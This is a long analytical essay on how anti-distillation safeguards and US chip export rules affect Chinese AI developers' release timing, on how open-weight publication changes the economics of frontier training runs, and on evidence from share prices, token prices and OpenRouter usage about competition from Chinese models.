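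The starting point is also uncertain. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 eight months behind, while DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July that China trailed the US by six to 18 months (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). He blamed a lack of computing power rather than a lack of talent. By his estimate, China could already have been more than nine months behind while its developers were still distilling.

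### Separating the safeguards from the compute rule

Renting computers abroad had let Chinese companies get around the chip controls. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German report, says that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. The Commerce Department's rule, which took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop this. Anyone supplying American chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs an export licence if the centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

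That limit affects some kinds of work far more than others. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. If training makes use of 40% of that, 750 chips perform

*750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10²²*

operations a day. One pass through 100 billion tokens of another model's answers, for a model with R1's active parameters, would take less than a day. Training a model like Kimi K2 Thinking from scratch, at Epoch AI's estimate of 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, would take more than five months, and K3 is much larger. So the rule chiefly restricts large training runs and the experiments behind them. It does little to stop a company training on answers it has already collected.

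The dates partly separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the compute rule. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, in November, and a training run of that size would have been well under way before the rule took effect. The rule therefore can't explain much of the slip from November to the end of the year, and that delay of about a month is the best evidence that the safeguards worked. By the sources' account, the rule could cause a second delay of three months or longer, which would exceed the delay caused by the safeguards.

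However, the rule may have had some effect before it came into force, because suppliers and customers expected it. The News International reports that Moonshot had recently cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. According to The Business Times, the price of renting a B300 chip fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November, and Asian data centres were sounding out American customers to replace Chinese ones. Rental prices change for many reasons, but these signs don't depend on anonymous insiders.

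Another comparison is Tencent, which said in November that its next model would be late and that development would slow. In EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), the analyst Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research attributes the delays at Chinese companies to chip controls. Neither Anthropic's September report nor the agencies' advisory names Tencent as a distiller. If it wasn't one, a chip shortage can delay a Chinese model independently of the safeguards, and may explain part of Z.ai's first delay too.

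The two causes also make each other worse. Suppose a stage of training takes two months, losing the teacher raises the compute it needs by half, and losing rented chips leaves the developer with two-thirds of its compute. Either loss alone would add one month. Both together would stretch the stage to 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5 months, a delay of two and a half months rather than two. The extra half month comes from the combination, so there is no single correct way to divide the delay between safeguards and chips.

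Neither restriction was complete. Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek model, both released in October, benefited from distilling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). That month, Anthropic reported that its new defences had cut the data harvested from Claude by at least 90%. Both reports could be true, since a developer blocked from one company's model can distill another's. Moonshot was also seeking replacement computing power, stepping up its efforts to rent in Europe and planning to approach Chinese chipmakers. Its forecast of a year between major releases assumes that those efforts fail.

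tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese developers' abilities into those they produce at home and those they derive from the United States. The second group includes distillation and smuggled chips, but also espionage, practice environments bought for reinforcement learning, and the help that American models give Chinese engineers in their daily work. They argue for concentrating on distillation because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to fix. Moonshot's change of teachers suggests that it won't be easy unless every strong American model has similar protection.

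### How far to trust the sources

Most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources. Two people told Reuters that GLM-5.5 had missed its planned date, but only one of them blamed the safeguards, and that person also gave the forecast for 2027. Z.ai and Moonshot did not immediately comment. Most other outlets that carried the story were repeating Reuters, so their reports add little evidence.

Insiders at a company that is behind schedule have an obvious reason to blame Washington rather than their own engineering. But anyone who says that safeguards against distillation slowed a Chinese developer also admits that the developer relied on distillation, which reflects badly on the company. American developers and officials benefit from reports that their measures work, but the sources here appear to be closer to the Chinese companies.

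Large models are often late. Uren describes how DeepSeek's V4 was badly delayed after the company failed to train it on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's. That happened before most of the recent safeguards, so one missed date at Z.ai is weak evidence by itself. Z.ai did release a different model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. The company built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Z.ai may have been adapting to a shortage of chips, or it may simply have had a good idea that was ready to sell.

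### What releases in 2027 could settle

Kimi K4's release date will be the clearest test of the compute forecast. Moonshot launched K3 on 15 July 2026, so K4 would come out in mid-January 2027 if the company kept to its usual interval, or in mid-July if the interval doubled. A summer launch would fit the forecast, while a launch before spring would mean that Moonshot had found enough chips or had been too pessimistic. If the rule is what matters, it should hurt Moonshot more than Z.ai, because Moonshot trains its models on rented capacity abroad, while Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

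For DeepSeek, the useful figure is the change in its lag, measured by the same method each time. If distillation is worth three to six months, a successor to V4 built without it should be 11 to 14 months behind by CAISI's method, rather than eight. A lag near eight months would mean either that DeepSeek had kept its access to American models' answers or that those answers were worth less than estimated. American developers' traffic records could help show which.

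Developers that do not distil would make a good comparison group. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), from a Chinese business news site, says that leaders at ByteDance have declared internally that the company does not. If that is true, a rough estimate of the safeguards' effect would be

*(change in the distillers' lag) − (change in ByteDance's lag)*

If the distillers fell back by four months and ByteDance by three, the safeguards would account for about one month and other factors for the other three. The estimate would be wrong if ByteDance distils after all, or if it can get chips more easily than the distillers, which is likely for such a rich company.

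The pattern of scores may also help distinguish the effect of the safeguards from that of a chip shortage. A developer that lost access to American models but kept its chips could still train a very large model with broad knowledge, though it would probably be weakest at reasoning and programming, which American models' answers teach well. A developer that lost its chips would have to train a smaller model, and factual recall should suffer first. If GLM-5.5 is released with all three trillion parameters and scores well on factual recall but poorly on programming, the safeguards will be the more likely explanation.

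## How openness changes the value of a training run

A frontier model earns most while customers have no cheap alternative to it, so it matters to American developers whether Moonshot's next model arrives in January or July. A simple formula roughly estimates what each month of their lead over Chinese models is worth and which developers would lose most by giving it up.

### What a month of lead is worth

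Suppose a developer pays for a model, earns a steady profit until a cheap substitute appears, and then keeps part of that profit until the model is obsolete. The value of the training run is

*V = π[L + s(H − L)] − F*

where

- *V* is the developer's total gain or loss on the model
- *π* is the monthly profit during the lead, after the cost of serving customers
- *L* is the lead time, in months
- *H* is the model's commercial life, in months from release until customers stop buying it
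- *s* is the share of the monthly profit that the developer keeps once a cheap substitute exists
- *F* is the development cost

This example sets *F* at $1.5 billion, the figure Matsuoka assumes for a frontier run in 2026. The other inputs are illustrative: *π* is $200 million a month, *H* is 18 months and *s* is 0.3. With a six-month lead, the developer earns $1.2 billion during the lead and $60 million a month for the remaining 12 months, or $720 million. Subtracting *F* leaves $420 million. A nine-month lead raises that to $840 million. If the developer publishes the weights at release, *L* is zero and it loses $420 million. It breaks even with a lead of three months.

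Each extra month of lead replaces a month at $60 million with a month at $200 million, so it is worth *π(1 − s)*, or $140 million. A developer that keeps more of its profit through other products therefore loses less from openness:

| Share of profit kept (*s*) | Published at release | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 9-month lead | Value of one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −$1,140 million | −$600 million | −$60 million | $480 million | $180 million |
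| 0.3 | −$420 million | $0 | $420 million | $840 million | $140 million |
| 0.6 | $660 million | $900 million | $1,140 million | $1,380 million | $80 million |

With these inputs, any developer that keeps more than about 42% of its profit can publish at release and still cover the cost of the run, though it would earn more by waiting.

A developer that publishes its model loses only the lead it would otherwise have had, and rivals make progress of their own. By the 2026 estimates, the best Chinese models are two to eight months behind. If those lags were also lead times, a closed model would end up between a loss of $140 million and a gain of $700 million, and publishing at release would cost between $280 million and $1.12 billion. But a benchmark lag is a poor measure of *L*, which also depends on the rival's usefulness and price. *L* is also shorter if another American company offers a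 cheap substitute first.

The formula probably understates the loss from publication because it uses the same *s* in every case. A rival that catches up sells a similar model, whereas anyone who downloads published weights can sell the identical one. If publishing cut *s* to 0.15, the loss would grow from $420 million to $960 million.

### What a developer keeps after the lead

The value of *s* depends on how many customers stay and how large a premium they will pay over the cheap substitute. If 40% of the business stays and its profit margin falls by a quarter, *s* is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.

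Customers have reasons to stay even when another model is just as good. Economists use the term "complementary assets" for the other things a customer buys along with an innovation. Taboga lists several that protect AI companies, including bundled products, the cost of switching, trust backed by a contract, and enough computers to serve everyone. Moonshot didn't have enough computers after it launched Kimi K3, and had to temporarily stop taking new subscribers. Data from customers' use of a model may also help, though Taboga is less sure this advantage will last, since rivals may be able to acquire much of it through distillation.

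Share prices offer some evidence that these assets matter. Taboga compared closing prices on 15 and 17 July 2026, around K3's launch. Z.ai's shares fell 35.1% and MiniMax's 17.1%, while Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses besides AI models, fell 0.7% and 1.3%. Futures tied to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell 1.8% and 5%. Taboga concludes that open models move profit around the industry rather than eliminate it, and that companies selling little except a model are the most exposed. The falls are consistent with that, but Z.ai and MiniMax were also K3's closest competitors and might have lost customers to it whatever else they sold. Company earnings reports, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also affected markets that week.

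Matsuoka describes two ways the price of the best models could behave. Under "sticky" pricing, contracts and legal requirements keep it high even as ordinary AI gets cheaper. Under "coupled" pricing, customers use software that sends each request to the cheapest adequate model, which keeps the price of the best models at a fixed multiple of the price of cheap ones. Matsuoka sets that multiple at seven. If the price of cheap models fell by 90%, the price of the best models would too, and *s* would be low even for a developer that kept all its customers.

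### What frontier training costs

Outsiders have to estimate most training costs from the hardware a developer used and how long it ran. The figures below come from Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, from Taboga, who cites Stanford University's AI Index for three of them, and from Matsuoka:

| Model | Release | Estimated cost of training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | $43,000 |
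| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4–5 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $79 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | $192 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | $170 million |
| DeepSeek R1, including its base model | January 2025 | $5.9 million |
| GPT-4.5 | Early 2025 | $500 million |
| A frontier run | 2026 | $1.5 billion (assumed) |

Grogan cites a study which found that the cost of frontier training had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, GPT-4's $79 million in March 2023 would have grown to roughly $1.5 billion by July 2026. Matsuoka's assumption is therefore in line with the earlier trend, but well below the $5–10 billion that Amodei predicted in April 2024 for runs in 2025 and 2026. Costs don't rise with every release. OpenAI used less computation in GPT-5's main training than in GPT-4.5's, and relied more on the training that comes afterwards.

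Grogan argues that expensive training gives a developer no lasting protection. His main evidence is DeepSeek R1, whose cost he puts at about a thousandth of Amodei's prediction. That comparison is misleading because DeepSeek's figure is mostly self-reported and excludes the research and experiments behind the model, and because R1 matched OpenAI's o1 rather than the models Amodei was predicting. But Grogan's conclusion doesn't depend on the ratio. In the formula, *F* only reduces the developer's return. A high training cost protects the developer only if rivals have to pay a similar amount, and followers can often pay far less.

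*F* also excludes most of the research cost. If a $1.5 billion run accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending, the share Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, the whole programme would cost $15.6 billion, and the illustrative profit of $200 million a month would fall far short of covering it.

Actual profits can be much larger, though. Anthropic had more than $13 billion left after serving customers in the first half of 2026, or about $2.2 billion a month across all its models. With that as *π* and $15.6 billion as *F*, the break-even lead is about two and a half months, close to the three months in the base example. The reason is that break-even depends on the ratio of cost to monthly profit:

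*L\* = (F/π − sH) / (1 − s)*

where *L\** is the shortest lead that covers the cost. *F/π* is 7.5 months in the base example and about 7.2 with the larger figures. The close match is partly luck, since it combines one company's research habits in 2024 with another's income in 2026 and ignores salaries, which would lengthen the break-even lead.

### How falling costs shorten every lead

A developer can keep its weights private, stop anyone from distilling its models and still lose its lead, because the cost of any given level of ability falls quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level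 science test, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

The cost of matching a score falls fastest when a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. In the formula, that premium is the profit earned during *L*.

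Other researchers have found slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and found that prices fell by about half each year after adjusting for quality. Zhu followed prices across the market, while Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest model that reached each score, so Zhu's slower decline is unsurprising. Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those that developers may have trained on changed the annual rate of decline by two-thirds, though it barely changed the ranking of the models.

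To see what these rates could mean for a lead, suppose that customers start to leave once they can buy the same ability for a fifth of its original price. That threshold is invented, and the other inputs are those of the base example:

| Estimate | Fall in a year | Months until the price is a fifth | Value of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, just after a score is first reached | 75-fold | 4.5 | $210 million |
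| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 7.5 | $630 million |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | 8.4 to 12 | $760 million to $1.26 billion |
| Zhu | 2-fold | 26 | $2.1 billion |

In the last row, the lead outlasts the model's 18-month life. Customers may also care more about the price of a finished piece of work than the price of a token. Zhu found that the price of finished work had stopped falling over the period the data covered, because reasoning models use many more tokens. A model with a low price per token is a weaker substitute if it needs three times as many tokens to do the same job.

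Tabarrok (2026) concludes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading developers less than they appear to, because those developers' own models also become cheaper at any given level of capability. A customer who moves from o3 to Luna is still OpenAI's customer. But OpenAI now earns far less per question unless its own costs have fallen just as fast, and it had to pay for another model to keep the customer.

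Rapidly falling costs also weaken the objection to publishing. If a lead would otherwise last 12 months, a developer that publishes at release gives up 12 × $140 million, or $1.68 billion. If it would last only four and a half months, the developer gives up $630 million. The effects of publishing and falling costs are hard to separate, because published models and methods are probably one reason costs fall so quickly.

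The base example may also be too optimistic in holding *s* constant at 0.3 after the lead ends. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. If that gap persists, a customer could run an equivalent of the developer's model at home for the last six months of its 18-month life. If *s* instead fell steadily from 0.3 at the end of a six-month lead to zero at month 18, the gain would shrink from $420 million to $60 million.

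### Paying for the next run

A developer needs its profits soon, partly because investors want a return for waiting. Discounting future profits at 20% a year cuts the value of the run with a six-month lead from $420 million to about $250 million. Spending on the run also starts months before the first sale, which lowers the value further.

On Matsuoka's assumptions, the cost of a frontier run grows by a factor of 1.875 a year, so a successor trained 18 months later would cost about $3.85 billion. If investors paid for the first run and let the developer reinvest everything it earned, a six-month lead would earn enough to cover half the cost of the successor, while publishing at release would cover 28%. Publishing at release would therefore require investors to supply $2.8 billion instead of $1.9 billion, to a business that had just made a smaller profit.

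Investors have been willing to fill such gaps. Epoch AI put Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 at about $9.7 billion, more than twice its revenue. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, shows Anthropic spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, with that spending growing fourfold a year. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If lost profit forces a developer to train a weaker successor, the developer may lose money again, because the successor will probably have a shorter lead.

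Some investors also earn money from a training run in ways that *V* does not include. Grogan describes how Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic, which uses Amazon as its main cloud provider, so part of the investment came back to Amazon as revenue. A backer like that may be willing to fund a run that loses money for the developer. It may also mind openness less, since published models also need computers to run on.

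### Appropriability

The problem of funding work that others can copy is much older than AI. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) treated invention as the production of information. Information costs very little to pass on, so society makes the best use of it when it is free to everyone, but then nobody can recover the cost of producing it. In a market economy, inventors earn money by restricting access to their discoveries, and the more successfully they do so, the less use society gets from them.

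In economics, an innovation's appropriability is the share of its value that its developer can keep as profit. Arrow thought that information could never be fully appropriable, whatever the law said, because any buyer can reproduce it cheaply and become a competitor. An inventor can refuse to sell the information and use it privately, but may not be best able to exploit it, as Harvey showed when it made Moonshot's K3 better at legal work. API access is a compromise between selling information and keeping it secret. But Arrow wrote that using information productively is "bound to reveal it, at least in part", and a company that trains on Claude's answers takes advantage of this.

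Arrow expected appropriability to be lowest for basic research. In one of the paper's examples, someone discovers through expensive tests that a metal resists heat, and another inventor hears of it and examines related metals. The second inventor ought to pay for using the first one's discovery, but no workable patent system could trace and price every such use. The Transformer is a good modern example, since Google's competitors built their language models on a design that Google's researchers published in 2017.

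Arrow concluded that private companies would invest less in research than would be best for society, because research is risky, others capture much of its value, and a discovery costs the same to make however many people use it. That conclusion supports the fear that openness will leave training runs short of money.

But Arrow also found, in the same paper, that a monopolist gains less from a new invention than an inventor in a competitive industry does, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already has. Suppose a new AI model would earn $250 million a month. For a developer whose current model still earns $200 million, the new one adds only $50 million. If a cheap substitute has already cut the current model's profit to $60 million, the new one adds $190 million. So a secure lead can make a developer less eager to train the next model, even though it supplies the money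 to do so. Arrow's proof covers inventions that reduce costs and assumes that the inventor can charge for them, so the argument applies only if the new model will have some lead of its own. Publishing older models may therefore do less harm to investment than publishing each new one at release.

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that innovators in American business captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Their initial share was about 7%, and the profits then eroded by roughly a fifth each year. Nordhaus inferred these figures from profits and productivity across the economy, not from individual inventions, so they are a rough average and may not fit AI. The 2.2% measures appropriability, the innovator's share of the benefit to everyone, so it is not an estimate of *s*, which is a share of the developer's own earlier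 profit. Still, it shows that innovators can keep a tiny part of the value they create and continue to innovate.

### The developer's return and society's

A developer's private return is its own profit. The social return also includes the benefit to customers, competitors and everyone else, minus any harm. Openness can raise the social return while lowering the private one, because much of what the developer loses goes to its customers.

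To extend the base example, suppose that during the lead customers get $200 million a month of benefit beyond what they pay. When a cheap substitute arrives, the $140 million a month that the developer loses goes to those customers as lower prices. People who could not afford the model before now start using it and gain another $100 million. All the customer figures are illustrative:

| Benefit per month | During the lead | With a cheap substitute |
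|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit | $200 million | $60 million |
| Existing customers | $200 million | $340 million |
| New customers | None | $100 million |
| Total | $400 million | $500 million |

Over 18 months, a model with a six-month lead produces a social return of $6.9 billion after its development cost, compared with $7.5 billion for a model published at release. Publication therefore adds $600 million to the social return, but it turns the developer's $420 million profit into a $420 million loss.

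Whether publishing a model benefits society depends on the timing of the decision. Once the developer has trained the model, publishing it makes society better off. But if the developer expects from the start that it will have to publish at release, it won't train the model, and society loses $6.9 billion. A government that forced publication whenever a finished model would be useful would gain each time, until developers stopped producing models worth publishing. People who praise open models and people who worry about the next training run may both be right, because the first group is considering existing models and the second future ones.

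The new users' $100 million doesn't include what other developers learn from a published model. Arrow thought that research goes best when everyone can build on all the available results, which suggests this benefit could be large. But if misuse after publication caused more than $100 million of harm a month in this example, and other developers learned nothing from the model, both returns would fall.

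Paying the developer from public funds could secure the benefits of publication without deterring the training run. In the example, $420 million would let the developer publish at release and break even, and $840 million would leave it as well off as with a six-month lead. Arrow favoured public or charitable funding for research, but warned that governments find it hard to decide how much to spend and to ensure the money is used well. A company that can pass all its costs to the taxpayer has little reason to keep them down.

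A developer can also wait to publish the weights until its lead has ended. By then it has already lost most of the extra profit, so publishing costs it much less, though it may still lose some customers who would have stayed. Society still gets the model, but later than it would like.

Arrow's conclusion that companies invest too little may not hold for frontier AI. When a developer uses a slightly better model to win customers from a rival, its profit includes money the rival would otherwise have earned, while society gains only the improvement. Several companies may also pay for nearly identical experiments. In those cases the private return can exceed the social return, and society might be able to do without a training run that openness made unprofitable.

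An American official also has to decide whose benefits to count. If Chinese companies collect much of the gain from a published American model, the world may be better off while the United States is not. With Chinese models, the Chinese developers pay for the training, and American companies such as Harvey and Cursor share the benefits.

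## What prices, usage and revenue show so far

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, nearly two years ago, so any damage that Chinese models do to American AI developers should have begun to appear in share prices, usage and sales. Software developers have moved a lot of work to Chinese models, but American AI developers' reported sales have so far kept growing very fast. Chinese AI developers earn nothing from many of the companies that use their models, and some of these developers have begun to charge more and publish less.

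### How investors reacted to R1 and K3

Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared share prices around the releases of R1 and of Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July 2026. Each figure is the change from the closing price on the first day to the closing price on the last:

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
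| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology companies) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |

The American market fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. Taboga interprets R1 as news about cost. DeepSeek reported that training R1's base model cost $5.6 million, and it charged $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. If strong models were that cheap to build and run, AI companies might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed. Nvidia, which sells those chips, lost a sixth of its value.

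Moonshot priced K3 close to the leading American models, so it gave investors no such reason to expect cheaper AI. They learned instead that one more company could supply nearly the best quality at roughly the going price. That was worst for companies selling similar models. Until K3 appeared, Z.ai had the highest-scoring open-weight model and MiniMax had the only one that could take images and video directly.

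The contrast between chipmakers and Chinese developers is partly due to timing, since Z.ai and MiniMax were not yet listed in January 2025. But most of the companies that were listed both times fit Taboga's interpretation. Nvidia fell much less in July 2026, even though investors were already marking down chip shares. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, which all build their own models, did worse than they had in 2025. Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, is an exception.

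Taboga does not claim that the two models caused these falls. Companies were reporting their earnings in both periods, and the second also included the wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Good news on the same days could also have hidden part of the damage, so the models' effect could be larger than the measured falls. The choice of dates also makes finding a fall more likely, because R1 came out on 20 January but Taboga measures the period from the 24th to the 27th, when most of the price movement happened.

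A fuller study would start by removing the movement that a share normally makes with the rest of the market:

*abnormal return = r − βm*

Here *r* is the share's return, *m* is the market's return, and *β* is how strongly the share usually follows the market. If Nvidia's *β* were 2, the 1.5% fall in the S&P 500 would account for three of the 17 percentage points, leaving 14. But R1 may also have caused the market's fall, in which case the formula would subtract part of the effect it is supposed to measure.

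The fear behind the January fall has not come true so far. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga attributes this to cheaper tokens, which led people to use many more of them, and to reasoning models and agents, which need more tokens per task.

### What the models cost to use

Taboga also collected prices from July 2026. The last column is what Artificial Analysis paid to run its whole set of tests on each model, which takes account of how many tokens a model needs to finish its work:

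| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second | Cost of the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | 73 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | 58 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | 69 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | 33 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | 177 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6 | 52 | $640 |

K3's tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the test set on K3 cost only 29% less. K3 generated about 130 million tokens in the process, roughly twice the median for other models. It was also the slowest model in the table. The cheapest was Grok 4.5, an American model, which scored somewhat lower than K3 but completed the tests at about a quarter of the cost.

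Since January 2025, the price gap between the most expensive American model and the strongest Chinese open-weight model has narrowed from about 27-fold to about threefold, mainly because the Chinese price rose. In Taboga's lists, the American price fell from $60 for o1-preview to $50 for Fable 5, while the Chinese price rose from $2.19 for R1 to $15 for K3. Two dates and a handful of models are thin evidence, but they don't suggest that cheap Chinese models have forced American companies to sell their best models at low prices.

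### Usage on OpenRouter

Developers can use OpenRouter, an online marketplace, to send requests to many companies' models through a single API. Switching there is unusually easy, and the site's figures are the best public record of which models people choose. Taboga used them to estimate weekly use of the closed models sold by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI:

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models of the four companies | Their share |
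|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion tokens | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

Use of the four companies' models grew nearly fortyfold in 18 months, while their share fell by almost two-thirds, to 23%. The share hardly moved in the year after R1, then fell sharply in the first half of 2026. K3 came out only days before the last measurement, so it can't explain much of the drop. The other 77% includes American open-weight models and those of smaller developers as well as Chinese models.

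Chinese models have clearly taken a large share of American companies' usage on OpenRouter, though estimates differ. Park's *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%* cites a CNBC investigation, published on 7 July, which found that the Chinese share had been at least 30% in every week since early February and had peaked at 46%, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) gives a Bloomberg figure of roughly 60% and another estimate of 63% for the first week of July. The journalists probably counted different customers or models, but all of them found a steep rise.

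Tokens are a poor guide to money, however. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, in which closed models averaged $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. At those prices, the four companies' 23% of tokens in July 2026 would still have brought in about 70% of what customers spent:

*(13.19 × 1.86) ÷ (13.19 × 1.86 + 44.81 × 0.23) ≈ 0.70*

The same prices give a rough upper limit on the revenue the four companies lost. If they had kept a 62% share of July's traffic, they would have served about 36 trillion tokens a week instead of 13. If every token of that difference were a lost sale at $1.86 per million, the loss would be $2.2 billion a year. The true loss is surely lower, because customers would not have bought so many tokens at the higher price.

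OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. The research firm Sacra, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimated the company's annual revenue at $140 million in July. OpenRouter charges customers about 5% of what they spend, which implies that they spend around $2.8 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized sales alone were more than 20 times that in the third quarter.

OpenRouter's customers are also atypical, since most are developers who want to compare models. A company that has settled on Claude can avoid the fee by buying from Anthropic directly. The data leave out ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions and large companies' private contracts. For these reasons, they probably overstate the Chinese share of paid use. But they also leave out companies that run downloaded Chinese models on their own servers.

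### Chinese models inside American companies

Two committees of the House of Representatives spent seven months investigating that hidden use and published their report on 20 November 2026. Their examples were Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

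Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer. Spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely American companies use these models, as the committees pointed out. Alibaba also collects no income from Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges.

It is harder to tell how much DoorDash depends on Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the company had made "non-trivial" use of 25 families of them, which DoorDash defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs per family. DoorDash could therefore have spent as little as $125,000, a trivial sum for a company of its size, or much more.

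The committees also reported that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The committees chose the three companies as examples, so those companies can't be used to estimate how many American businesses run Chinese models. The two Republican chairmen want the federal government to fund an American alternative, and evidence that Chinese models are widely used helps their case.

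Still, the companies described their own use and had little reason to exaggerate it to a hostile committee. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among their uses. Apart from coding, these are routine tasks for which a business may never need the best model available.

### Why customers stay

The 2025 study that Taboga cites found that customers sent about 80% of their tokens to closed models, although open models performed about 90% as well. Taboga reports that closed models cost about six times as much, though the average prices quoted alongside imply eight times. Either way, customers paid a large premium on a site where they could switch models by changing a line of code. Moving more work to open models would have been worth an estimated $25 billion a year to the world economy.

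Taboga concludes that customers paid a premium for reliability, for tools that already worked together and to avoid the trouble of switching. But part of the premium may reflect ability. A model that scores 90% as high on a test can fail at the jobs a company uses AI for, which makes the remaining 10% worth a lot of money.

Complementary assets are easiest to see in programming. Anthropic's Claude Code combines a model with software that reads a company's files, makes changes, runs tests and recovers from errors. Customers decide what it can access and connect it to the automated systems that check and release their programs. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated that the product had 54% of the business market for AI coding and at least $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue. PitchBook's analysts expect a lead on benchmarks to fade within months but think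 the connections to customers' systems will keep customers for longer. They also consider Anthropic's heavy dependence on one product a risk.

A company that moves to a Chinese model has to rebuild the connections, rewrite its instructions and check the results again. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could replace those in most of its other uses almost immediately. Companies can presumably also replace an American model quickly if it answers isolated requests, but need longer if it is deep inside a product.

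Many customers can decide whether to switch models by calculating how long the move would take to pay for itself. If moving costs *C* and saves *S* a month, that takes *C/S* months. One developer whom Taboga cites estimated that an hour of AI-assisted programming cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. At 100 hours a month, a programmer would save about $950. For a team of ten, a $50,000 move would pay for itself in a little over five months, provided that DeepSeek did the work equally well. If it made more mistakes, the time spent fixing them could easily cost more than the saving. The start-up Lindy reportedly switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

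Contracts matter more to banks, hospitals, law firms and government offices, which need a supplier that will document how it handles data, accept legal liability and provide support when something breaks. A downloaded model comes with none of these commitments. Chinese law can also compel companies to cooperate with state intelligence services, which makes many Western customers unwilling to send data to a Chinese API. Airbnb largely avoided the data problem by running Qwen in the United States, and an American cloud company could offer other customers the missing commitments. Concerns about trust therefore protect American developers more from Chinese APIs than from Chinese models run in the United States.

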